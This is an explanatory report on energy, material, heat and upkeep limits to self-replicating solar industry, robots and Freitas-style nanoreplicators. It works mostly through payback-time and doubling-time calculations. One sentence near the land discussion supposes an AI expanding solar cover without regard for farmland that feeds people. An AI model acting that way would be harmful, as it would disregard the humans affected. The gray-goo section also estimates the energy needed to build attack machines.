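A panel could take less time to generate the energy used to make it if its materials required less energy to produce. The table gives Binder's figures for the energy needed to produce some of the main materials.

| Material | Embodied energy today (million joules per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
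| Silicon switching devices | 66 | 8 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |

The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy needed to make a material from natural raw materials. Chemists calculate it from the Gibbs free energy, the useful energy that a chemical change can release or must absorb. Aluminium ore, for example, contains aluminium bound to oxygen. Separating them takes at least 29 million joules per kilogram of metal, because recombining them can release that much useful energy. If a process used less, making aluminium and then burning it could produce a net gain of useful energy every time, which is impossible.

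The minimum energy needed to turn copper ore into metal is below zero because most copper ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy as it oxidises than the metal absorbs. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy in practice because miners must dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Binder's energy figures for silicon devices look too low. Splitting quartz into silicon and oxygen takes at least 30 million joules per kilogram of silicon, so a minimum of 8 million makes sense only for a device made mostly of other materials. Purifying the silicon and turning it into working switches takes far more energy than splitting the quartz. But Binder's solar design uses only 4 grams of these devices per square metre of panel. If the devices took 20 times as much energy to make as he assumes, the payback time of his main design would rise by only about two days.

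The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy. (The gap in the table is wider partly because embodied energy measures electricity by the fuel burned to generate it.) Decades of engineering have barely changed these ratios. Further savings usually require more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and building that equipment also takes energy. Some materials stay far above the minimum for other reasons. Titanium producers, for example, still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

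Even a perfectly efficient metal industry would cut the energy needed to make steel and aluminium by only a factor of two or three. Designers would have to use much less material to reduce the energy payback time from a year to days.

### A solar system built to last a year

Today's solar panels are heavy because they must survive outdoors for 25 years or more. Since durable machines are a poor investment in a fast-growing economy, Binder designs a complete solar power system to last only one year. He thinks nuclear and fossil-fuel plants could in principle return the energy used to build them about as quickly, but reactors are large and slow to build, and fossil fuels would run out.

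The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly, convert the sunlight to electricity. One layer uses visible light and the other near-infrared, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film takes 4.08 million joules per square metre to make, about half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 1.2 days.

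A complete system also needs wires and storage. In each hectare, copper cables carry the current to a central converter, which raises the voltage for an aluminium power line on steel towers. Energy is stored in batteries that turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust again as they discharge. These batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 per cent but need about ten times as much material.

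With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system takes 10.4 days to supply as much energy as it took to build. Panels account for 1.8 days, storage for 2.0, and cables, converters and the power line for 6.6. If manufacturers could make every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the total would be 3.4 days.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days leave out the energy needed to build the smelters, film plants and other factories. In today's economy this hardly matters, because a factory runs for decades and each product accounts for a tiny share of the energy used to build it. But in an economy that grows at a high rate r, the average factory has been running only for a time 1/r, so each product accounts for a much larger share.

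If a production step contributes t days to the payback time, and its factory must run for b days before the products embody as much energy as the factory does, then the step contributes t(1 + rb) days with the factory included. Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell that embodies 2.6 trillion joules. It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which embody about 62 trillion joules, so it breaks even after 16 days. The cell weighs about 200 tonnes and so embodies 13 million joules per kilogram. This is much less than the round figure of 100 million used earlier for machinery, because the cell is mostly concrete, carbon and steel.

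Over all 36 processes, the payback time comes to 10.4 + 154r days, with r measured per day. Since r cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible rate satisfies

154r² + 10.4r = 1

and so

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.0536 per day

The growth rate r of 0.0536 per day is about 20 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0536 = 13 days. If the factories took no energy to build, r would be 1/10.4 = 0.096 per day and the doubling time would be 7.2 days. Including the energy to build them nearly doubles this time. The factories also limit the gain from better panels and cables, so halving the 10.4 days would shorten the doubling time only from 13 days to between 10 and 11.

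Materials also spend time in processing, new panels have to wait for sunrise, and factories take weeks to build. These delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16. The table compares Binder's four designs.

| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time with factories | With delays as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage, used on site | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Storage, used on site | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
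| No storage, 1,000 km line | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Storage, 1,000 km line | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Storage speeds up the long-distance design because the line can then carry a steady current. Without storage, the line must be sized for the midday peak, which takes about two and a half times as much aluminium.

All these results assume that the factories stand next to each other. If every shipment between them took 12 days, the doubling times would still be at most about a month. Binder also tries replacing his lightweight factories with ones as capital-intensive as today's. The main design then doubles in 32 days, not counting any delays.

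### How much of this is proven

Nobody has built such a system, and several of its parts exist only in laboratories. Silicon wafers made up about 98 per cent of solar production in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE. Binder assumes that a mass-produced double-perovskite film would survive a year outdoors and be 25 per cent efficient, the top of the 22 to 25 per cent range he expects for finished panels. The record for a small laboratory cell of this kind is 28 per cent. One of the battery catalysts would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

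The film's embodied energy is also far below any figure in the published assessments. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists 16.6 to 19.9 kilowatt-hours (60 to 72 million joules) of electricity per square metre for turning silicon wafers into cells. That is about 15 times Binder's figure for a whole panel, even though it excludes purifying the silicon and growing the crystals. Beck's estimate for a complete silicon panel is about 260 times Binder's for the same peak power.

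Dropping silicon explains part of this difference. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) reports that double-layer panels that include silicon take nearly six times as much energy to make as those made entirely of perovskite. The remaining factor of about 40 would have to come mainly from replacing glass and frames with thin plastic and accepting a short life. Both changes are physically reasonable, but nobody has tested whether such a thin film can protect a panel from moisture and wind for a year.

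If the film achieved only the sixfold saving, the payback time of the main design would rise from 10.4 days to nearly three months. The same equation would then give a doubling time of about two months, which is longer than Binder's 13 days but still much shorter than today's panels allow.

Construction times are a more serious weakness. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate them, and its estimates range from two to five weeks per plant. This seems far too short for the factory that makes the silicon switches for the converters. Power switches are much simpler than AI processors, but they still need a chip factory, and TSMC's in Arizona took about three and a half years to start production. If the switch factory alone took one year to build, with the energy spent evenly over that year, the doubling time would be about 37 days instead of 13, even though the switches account for only about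 1 per cent of the direct energy.

These calculations give only the limit set by energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting would probably keep up, but suspects that vehicles, robots and chips could be slower because their supply chains are longer. On the evidence so far, an advanced solar power system could plausibly support doublings every month or two, but doubling in 13 days would require almost everything to work as designed.

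Smaller machines would not necessarily do much better. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they do not generate electricity or send power over long distances. Binder argues that even advanced nanotechnology would face the same energy requirements if it had to store energy overnight and move it across a country. He thinks the energy supply might allow it to double in several days if it used all its power on the spot, although very small machines have trouble getting rid of heat.

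### Minerals and land

At these speeds, an economy would soon reach the limits of the planet. Binder estimates that his film could supply 6,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts) if it covered all the land on Earth. This works out at 40 watts for every square metre, including Antarctica, where the sun is much too weak for that. From 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, it is

log₂(6,000 / 18) = 8.4

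doublings. They would take more than eight years at one doubling a year, but only about four and a half months at one every 16 days. Forethought's estimate of how many robots the Earth could support uses 5 per cent of incoming sunlight, or 10,000 terawatts, which is more than Binder's film could deliver even from all the land.

Some minerals would run short much earlier. The table shows how much power the system could supply before it used up the known reserves of each element, based on Binder's estimates of the quantities needed.

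| Element | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from 18 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 70 terawatts | 2.0 |
| Tin | 490 terawatts | 4.8 |
| Nickel | 540 terawatts | 4.9 |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | 5.9 |

Reserves are only the deposits that miners can profitably extract today, so these limits are not absolute. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks designers could find a perovskite that needs no caesium. Copper would be harder to avoid. By Binder's numbers, all identified copper resources, including those too poor to mine now, would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than a third of the land. This contradicts his statement that copper would begin to run short only after panels had covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, but this would increase the embodied energy.

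Solar film would cover an enormous area of land long before that. Supplying 18 terawatts takes about 450,000 square kilometres of film, the area of Sweden, plus extra to make up for battery losses. Supplying 1,000 terawatts takes 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that an economy uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added contribute 2.7. For small amounts of heat, their formula for the warming is

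ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q / ((1 − A) × S)

where T₀ is the Earth's surface temperature (288 kelvin), Q the waste heat per square metre, A the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3), and S the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre). Each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3°C. Today's energy use therefore causes about a hundredth of a degree of warming, and 1,000 terawatts of waste heat would cause about 0.6°C.

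The formula may slightly underestimate warming. Balbi and Lingam compare it with climate simulations by Flanner, who found 0.44 to 0.54°C of warming in 2100 for the continental United States and western Europe, where waste heat was about 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36°C for the same heat, although Balbi and Lingam also quote a range of up to 1.8°C.

Other estimates agree quite well when measured in doublings of energy use, though they appear to differ widely because they assume different growth rates. Various climate models give up to 1°C of warming over the next century. Chaisson projected about 10°C over 350 years, and Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year. At about 2 per cent a year, 350 years is ten doublings, and Balbi and Lingam's formula also gives 10°C after about ten.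 Their 1,000 years is about 14 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would double ten times in a decade.

These projections are for heat from fuels and reactors, which adds to the heat from the sun. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground, and they add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover. On bright desert sand that reflects 30 per cent of sunlight, a film that reflects 10 per cent would absorb an extra 40 watts per square metre, as much as it delivers in electricity. Over dark forest, the extra heat would be close to zero.

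Supplying 6,000 terawatts of electricity worldwide would add about 12 watts of heat per square metre if the extra heat equalled the electricity supplied. That is more than four times the present greenhouse effect of human emissions, and the formula gives 3.5°C of warming. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the same supply from nuclear power would cause about 10°C of warming. The oceans would delay some of this warming by years.

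People expanding solar power would run out of land before the heat became unbearable. At 1,000 terawatts, solar power would warm the Earth by perhaps 0.6°C but would need an area as large as North America, much of it probably farmland. An AI that did not need to feed anyone would not have to stop there to preserve farmland.

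## Energy and upkeep for machines working away from a grid

A robot that leaves a factory to clear land, string a power line or mend a pump has to carry its own energy, and each kilogram of battery reduces the weight of tools and cargo it can carry. It also has to get back before the battery runs out, and if it breaks down, another machine has to fetch it. A self-replicating machine system can't avoid such trips, because it has to build new mines and power stations on undeveloped land.

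### What a kilogram can store

The latest nickel-based lithium-ion cells for electric cars store up to 265 watt-hours per kilogram, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Cheaper iron-phosphate cells store up to 205 and sodium-ion cells up to 175. Electronics For You's *Silicon Anode Cell Reaches 500 Wh/kg On Standard Lines* reports that Amprius, a Californian company, claims 500 watt-hours per kilogram for an aircraft cell that it expects to sell from the last quarter of 2026.

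Fuels store far more. *Typical calorific values of fuels*, from the British government agency Forest Research, lists 11.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for heating oil, which is nearly the same as diesel, and 5.3 for oven-dry wood. Air-dried logs still contain 20 per cent water and provide 4.1. Freshly cut wood is about half water, which cuts its energy from 19.8 to 9.5 million joules per kilogram, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Comparison of Energy Values*.

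But a robot needs electricity, and small engines waste most of the energy in their fuel. The last column of the table uses assumed efficiencies of 30 per cent for a small diesel generator and 10 per cent for a small wood-fired steam engine.

| Store | Energy per kilogram | Electricity per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Iron-phosphate cell | 0.21 kWh | 0.21 kWh |
| Nickel-based cell | 0.27 kWh | 0.27 kWh |
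| Amprius cell (claimed) | 0.50 kWh | 0.50 kWh |
| Air-dried wood | 4.1 kWh | 0.4 kWh |
| Oven-dry wood | 5.3 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| Heating oil or diesel | 11.8 kWh | 3.5 kWh |

Dry wood burned in a steam engine gives a robot no more useful energy per kilogram than the best new batteries, and the robot would also have to carry the engine. Diesel still gives about 13 times as much as an ordinary nickel-based cell. To work for a day, a robot drawing 1 kilowatt would need about 90 kilograms of these cells, or 7 kilograms of diesel plus a generator.

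Diesel would suit a small outpost if someone delivered it. A litre contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, based on figures in *Fuel Properties Comparison*, from the US Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center. A thousand robots at 1 kilowatt each would use about 8,000 litres a day, or one large road tanker load every four days.

### How long humanoid robots run

Lee says a typical humanoid prototype runs for an hour or two on one charge. The makers of current models claim somewhat more. The table uses specifications from Unitree for its H2 Plus, from Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, and from *NEO*, 1X's page on a home robot whose American deliveries began in 2026. Average power is battery capacity divided by running time.

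| Robot | Battery | Running time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | 0.84 kWh | 4 hours | 210 watts |
| Unitree H2 Plus | 0.97 kWh | about 3 hours | 320 watts |
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 watts |

The H2 Plus's Nvidia computing module draws between 40 and 130 watts. At its highest setting, it would use about 40 per cent of the robot's average power.

All three averages are well below the 1 kilowatt that Binder assumes for a robot body, but the makers do not say how hard the robots were working. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) lists a running time of four hours for the 90-kilogram Atlas, or two hours with heavy lifting, so heavy work doubles the power it needs. An allowance of 1 kilowatt is sensible for a robot that digs and carries all day.

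The short running time is a small problem inside a factory. Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in three minutes. A battery charges in an hour and a half, so two per robot are enough for continuous work. NEO plugs itself in and needs six minutes of charging for each hour of running, so it could work about 91 per cent of the time.

NEO's battery limits how far it can travel from a charger. At its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it would cover about 20 kilometres in the four hours its battery lasts, so it would have to turn back after 10 kilometres even if it did no work on the way. It could carry spare batteries, but a day's supply of nickel-based cells would take up 19 kilograms of its 25-kilogram carrying limit. People are much less constrained by energy storage because body fat holds about 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, nearly as much as diesel, and they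 can keep working after missing a meal.

### A solar field for each robot

A robot cannot run on solar panels mounted on its body. In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and a 20 per cent efficient panel converts this to 40 watts. One square metre of panel on the robot's back would supply less than a fifth of the power NEO uses. The panels have to stay on the ground, and the robot has to keep returning to them to recharge.

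For a robot that draws 1 kilowatt continuously, the panel area is

1,000 / (0.20 × 200) = 25 square metres

and a million such robots need 25 square kilometres of panel. Solar farms also leave gaps between the rows, which can double the land they take up. If the AI that controls the robots runs in a data centre, Binder's figure of 0.4 kilowatts per robot adds another 10 square metres of panel each.

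To work continuously, each robot also needs 14 kilowatt-hours of storage for the 14 hours without useful sun, which takes about 68 kilograms of iron-phosphate cells. Charging losses raise each robot's panel area to about 27 square metres. A million robots would need 14 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, a little over 1 per cent of the capacity that vehicle makers installed worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's count.

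The robots could instead stop at night, which would remove the need for batteries. But a robot that works ten hours a day instead of 24 does less than half as much, so the builder would need 2.4 times as many robots. Storage is clearly cheaper, because it costs $1,400 per robot at roughly $100 per kilowatt-hour, whereas Binder's robot costs $30,000.

Supplying power through bad weather is harder. Running one robot for three days without sun would take 72 kilowatt-hours, or about 350 kilograms of battery cells. In England in December, sunlight averages only about 20 watts per square metre, so the same robot would need 250 square metres of panel. A desert would be a better site if the builder could choose.

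The area is small by the standards of farming or forestry, and lack of land would not prevent a million robots from running on solar power. The weight of the equipment is a bigger problem. Twenty-five square metres of ordinary glass panels weigh nearly 300 kilograms, or about 350 with the battery cells for one night, while the robots described above weigh between 30 and 90 kilograms. An off-grid population that copies itself therefore has to make several times its own weight in energy equipment, which is why energy payback time matters here too.

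### Robots that forage

A robot that could eat plants or insects would need neither a charger nor a solar field, and several groups have tried to build one. Around 2000, engineers in the west of England built SlugBot, which could find and pick up slugs but never got its power from them.

Researchers in Bristol then built the EcoBots, which used microbial fuel cells, where bacteria digest food and release electrons that flow through a circuit. EcoBot-II ran for 12 days on eight flies, which people put into its cells by hand. Eight flies contain at most a few thousand joules, so even with perfect conversion the robot would have averaged no more than about 3 milliwatts. It stored charge and then moved a few centimetres at a time. In 2010 EcoBot-III fed itself from a dispenser and got rid of its own waste, but any gain in power was too small to matter for industry.

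The same researchers later used larger fuel cells to light a urinal at the Glastonbury music festival. The 432 cells produced an average of 300 milliwatts from urine, about 1/700 of the power needed to run a single NEO.

Burning plants gives much more power than digesting them. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas made from wood, though people cut the wood and stoked the burners. In the 2000s the American military research agency DARPA funded the design of EATR, a vehicle that would gather twigs and leaves to fuel a steam engine. Its designers estimated that it could travel 160 kilometres on 68 kilograms of vegetation, but they never demonstrated the complete vehicle.

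Fuel is probably a bigger difficulty than the engine. With a 10 per cent efficient steam engine, a 1-kilowatt robot would need about 58 kilograms of air-dried wood a day, or a much greater weight of fresh wood. The robot would spend much of its time cutting, carrying and drying wood.

A robot that burns biomass would also need far more land than a solar-powered one. A productive forest or energy crop might add 1 kilogram of dry matter per square metre in a year. Burning this gives 19 million joules, or 0.6 watts averaged over the year, which the engine turns into 0.06 watts of electricity. Each robot therefore needs about 1.7 hectares, roughly 660 times the area of its solar panels, and a million robots need nearly 17,000 square kilometres.

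A foraging robot could run for a while on wood that has already grown. A hectare of mature forest with 200 tonnes of dry wood would fuel one robot for about 12 years. That might suit a few machines in a remote place, but a population that doubled every year would soon run out of forest within walking distance. Solar panels are much more promising for a growing population, and nobody has yet demonstrated a foraging robot that does useful work.

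### How wear slows growth

Machines also wear out while they multiply. If a machine takes T years to make a copy of itself, and lasts L years on average, a stock of N machines gains N/T a year and loses N/L. The net growth rate is

r = 1/T − 1/L

If T is one year and L is two years, r is 0.5 per year and the stock doubles in 1.4 years. In the table, T stays at one year and the lifetime L varies.

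| Average lifetime | Net growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No wear | 1.0 | 0.69 years |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 0.77 years |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 0.87 years |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.4 years |
| 1.1 years | 0.09 | 7.6 years |
| 1 year | 0 | never |

The formula assumes that a new machine is as likely to fail as an old one. If every machine lasted exactly two years, r would be 0.80 instead of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for solar panels. A growing stock consists mostly of young machines, which seldom wear out, though accidents can still disable them.

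Wear matters less when machines copy themselves quickly. If machines copied themselves in a tenth of a year and lasted two years, wear would lower the growth rate only from 10 to 9.5 per year.

T and L refer to the whole machine system, including mines and factories. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output, so doubling their production to replace worn-out ones would take about another 2 per cent of output. Such an economy could tolerate short-lived robots, but a small outpost consisting mostly of robots, panels and batteries could not.

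### How often robots break down

The International Federation of Robotics estimates the world's stock of fixed industrial robots by assuming 12 years of service. Mobile robots working outdoors have done much worse. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, at the University of South Florida, studied the failure records of field robots in the early 2000s and found an average of about eight hours between failures. A follow-up found about 24 hours. Those robots were small, early models working on rubble and rough ground, so the figures suggest that outdoor work is hard on robots but are less useful as estimates for today's models.

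Manufacturers publish little about humanoid robot failures. Figure 02, the predecessor of the robot in the table, worked about 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant, and its maker reported that the forearm caused the most hardware problems. Those hours amount to less than two months of continuous work, which is too short to show that the robot can last for years.

Manufacturers' specifications also give some indication of how long parts last, though they are ratings rather than measured failures. 1X rates the tendon drives that move NEO's joints for 2 million cycles at normal load. A joint that moved once every ten seconds, day and night, would reach this in about 230 days. At three times the normal load, the rating drops to 100,000 cycles, which the joint would reach in less than 12 days at the same pace. Unitree gives the H2 Plus a 12-month warranty.

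Batteries wear out quickly too. A NEO that worked around the clock would go through about 2,000 full charges a year, and lithium-ion cells commonly last 1,000 to 3,000 charges, so it would need a new battery every six to eighteen months.

### Can robots keep each other running?

Lee suspects that upkeep slowed the spread of Starship's delivery robots, and he expects the same trouble with humanoids. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas the humanoid he imagines in Cotra and Lee goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. He thinks no business would want it, however cheaply it could be made.

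The obvious reply is that an economy with plenty of robots has plenty of repairers. The design of Atlas already makes their work easier: The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all its limbs can be swapped in under five minutes. Suppose a robot works F hours between failures, and each repair takes R hours of another robot's time while the broken one stands idle. The share of robot time left for other work is

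(F − R) / (F + R)

If robots repair each other, a failure every 168 working hours and a two-hour repair leave 98 per cent of their time for other work. With a failure every eight working hours, the share falls to 60 per cent. Robots that took longer to repair than they ran between failures would spend all their working time on repairs. Away from base, the repair time includes the walk to the broken machine and back.

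Robot labour makes frequent repairs practical, but each repair may also need parts. If 28 motor units account for half the cost of a robot, as in the earlier figures for humanoids, one unit costs about 1.8 per cent of the robot. Replacing one unit every week would use parts worth 93 per cent of the robot each year. If a system made only robots, and each took a year to copy itself, almost all its output would then go into spare parts. Its growth rate would fall from 1 to 0.07 a year, and doubling would take nearly ten years.

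Repairers could avoid most of this cost by mending the motor units instead of replacing them. If a new bearing or gear costs a tenth as much as the whole unit, weekly repairs cost 9 per cent of a robot's value a year and the growth rate is 0.91. People often throw away a worn unit because a technician's time costs more than a new unit. Cheap robot labour would change that if the robots had hands good enough for the work and a supply of bearings.

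Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week. But if it replaced the motor units instead of repairing them, it would need 52,000 new units a year, as many as go into nearly 1,900 new robots. These would cost between $28 million and $140 million a year at the parts prices given earlier. A rich organisation could afford this, but it would have to keep buying or making precision parts.

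Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Better control would also reduce wear. 1X rates a tendon drive for 20 times as many cycles at normal load as at three times that load. If an AI shared heavy loads between robots and kept them from falling, the robots would need far fewer spare parts.

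## Microscopic replicators and the limits of heat, materials and spread

A replicator the size of a bacterium would feed on whatever it landed on and copy itself long before it wore out, so it would not need a charger, a solar field or a repair crew. In the gray goo scenario, such machines turn the living world into more of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made the first detailed estimate of how long this would take. He starts with copying speed alone and then adds the limits one at a time.

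### Two hours with nothing in the way

The imagined replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, roughly as much as the smallest cell that could live on its own. It has a simple computer and two arms, each of which places about a million atoms a second. The arms could therefore place every atom in under a minute, and Freitas allows 100 seconds for a whole copy.

If τ is the replication time, the total mass grows as

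M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

The machine is mostly carbon, so he lets the population grow until it has used all the carbon in living things, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Starting from one replicator, the mass has to increase by a factor of 7 × 10³², which takes

t = 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that each part of an unfinished copy starts work as soon as it is in place. If a copy starts work only when it is complete, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs 109 doublings, or about three hours.

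### Wind and scarce elements

The replicators also have to reach their food. With N release sites spread evenly over the Earth, and a top speed v, the time to cover the planet is at least

t = √(4πR² / N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius. At 10 metres per second, about the average wind speed, machines from a single site need about a month. A hundred sites would cut this to three days, and a million to 40 minutes.

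Freitas concludes that enough release sites would remove this limit, but someone would have to travel to each one. A million sites would be about 20 kilometres apart, so visiting them all would take around 25,000 hours of flying, or about a day with a thousand airliners. The one-month figure is also optimistic, because winds carry air around one hemisphere in a few weeks but take about a year to mix it across the equator.

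Scarce elements slow copying because a machine has to process more material to find them. The table compares published designs for nanomachine parts with the richest common source of each element, either living tissue or the Earth's crust.

| Element | Share of the machine | Share of the source | Copying takes longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 3.7–8.0% | 0.20% | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.03% | up to 26 |
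| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | 1.3% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.71% | up to 13 |

In the worst case, the need for sulphur would extend the two hours to three and a half days. Living things contain only enough sulphur for a tenth to a quarter of the machines that their carbon could make, so the rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil. A designer could probably avoid most of this problem by choosing parts that need less sulphur.

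### The heat of copying

Building a kilogram of replicators takes energy, most of which ends up as heat. Freitas assumes 100 million joules per kilogram, which is Drexler's estimate for molecular manufacturing that makes no special effort to save energy, and also the round figure used earlier for ordinary machinery. At that figure, a factory that copies itself in a year gives off heat at about 3 watts per kilogram, while a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds gives off a million watts per kilogram.

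A single replicator is so small that its surroundings easily carry away its heat, but a solid lump of them half a millimetre across would boil the water around it. The machines would have to stay thinly spread or work more slowly.

The whole planet has a similar problem. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If the replicators release a total heat E and must keep the average surface temperature below T, they need at least

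t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where S is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. The second column of the table gives the times that Freitas calculates for the last doubling. The third applies the same formula to a smaller amount of heat, for reasons given below.

| Warming | Time according to Freitas | Time to release 10²³ joules |
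|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 4 months |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 39°C | 6–7 weeks | 10 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 3 days |

Heat ends exponential growth very early. If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and warming of the Earth is limited to 19°C, they reach the limit when their total mass is 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. After that, their total heat output cannot rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

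The 20-month figure seems too long. Freitas gets it by multiplying Drexler's estimate of 100 million joules per kilogram by the mass of all living things, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. But Drexler's estimate is for each kilogram of finished machine, and less than a quarter of living matter is carbon that could go into machines. Elsewhere, Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, so the replicators could not get five times as much from their food. Releasing 10²³ joules within the 4°C limit would take about four months. This fits his separate estimate, based on heat escaping through a thin layer of still air over the vegetation, that a six-month conversion would cause 4°C of warming.

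The replicators might not be able to finish, because they would run out of fuel before they ran out of carbon. Food provides 10 to 19 million joules per kilogram, so each machine would have to burn between five and ten times its own weight in food to build a copy, while about four times its weight would supply the carbon. They would need sunlight to power the rest of the copying.

So the heat limit is probably several months rather than 20 months, still more than a thousand times longer than two hours. Faster conversion would be hotter and easier to notice. Freitas chose 4°C as roughly the warming that climatologists would have detected immediately in 2000. Today they would notice a much smaller rise, and satellites would probably detect hot patches of ground before the global average temperature rose.

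The limit depends heavily on how much energy it takes to build each kilogram of replicator. Drexler has suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need only 0.1 million joules per kilogram. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water, but nobody has a design for such a machine. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants absorb about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so an early machine is unlikely to do hundreds of times better.

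### Slower and better hidden replicators

Replicators could produce less warming by working slowly. If they took 20 years to consume the biosphere, their waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.1°C. But plants would keep growing back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year to outpace this regrowth, and people would see the forests disappearing.

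He also considers replicators that first multiply elsewhere, such as on the seabed, where they could use methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, which together contain far more carbon than all living things. He argues that their heat would make them detectable once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes and released 0.005 watts per square metre. This is hard to believe, because by his own figures about ten times as much heat flows out of the Earth naturally, and currents would mix the replicators' heat into the water above. Lack of energy is a better reason to doubt this variant. Turning methane and carbon dioxide into carbon and water releases only 0.5 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so the machines would have to process 200 kilograms for each kilogram they built, or bring oxygen down from the surface.

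Airborne replicators would use sunlight and carbon dioxide. Freitas calculates that the smallest practical version, with a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, could copy itself in about 46 minutes. If spreading on the wind took no time, they would block out the sun in two days, going from 1 per cent dimming to darkness in only three and a half hours. After that they would shade one another and could no longer grow exponentially. This variant would give the least warning, but it would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and he thinks such a machine would be very difficult to design. As a defence, he proposes other nanomachines that sweep the air with nets.

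A replicator made of silicon, aluminium and iron could grow on bare rock. Most rock contains little usable energy, so this one would also depend on sunlight. Even if it covered all the land and used sunlight efficiently, it would take 2.6 years to build up as much mass as all living things.

He thinks the nearest danger might be a much simpler machine that consumes one uniform material, such as road tar or tyre rubber. The world's roads contain only about 0.6 per cent as much mass as living matter, but the replicators would spread along them to every city.

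### Killing without converting

These estimates all assume that the replicators turn their surroundings into more replicators. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected within weeks that they would not need to. They could turn a tenth of the nearby living matter into copies, then cut up the rest and store it for later. This would destroy just as much life but produce about a tenth of the heat, which would shorten the estimate of four to six months to 12–18 days.

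The objection is right and probably extends beyond his example. A fungus that reached North America around 1900 killed some four billion chestnut trees within fifty years, although it attacked only a thin layer beneath the bark. Killing a tree takes a tiny fraction of the energy in its wood.

Freitas had considered a similar case. In his most difficult scenario, the replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying. By his formula, about 40 grams of machines inside a human body could kill a person in one second. Building that much for each of eight billion people would release roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ joules, as much energy as humanity uses in half an hour. The heat limit therefore protects the biosphere from total conversion but gives people almost no protection from machines built to attack them. They would still need weeks to spread from one place.

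McCluskey also doubts that early detection would be enough, since it did not stop AIDS and often does not stop wildfires or invasions. Freitas is more hopeful because defenders can stockpile machines in advance, those machines do not have to hide or replicate, and destroying a complicated machine is easier than building one. But most of his defences are nanomachines as advanced as the replicators, so they would help only if the defenders had built them first.

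### Whether anyone could build one

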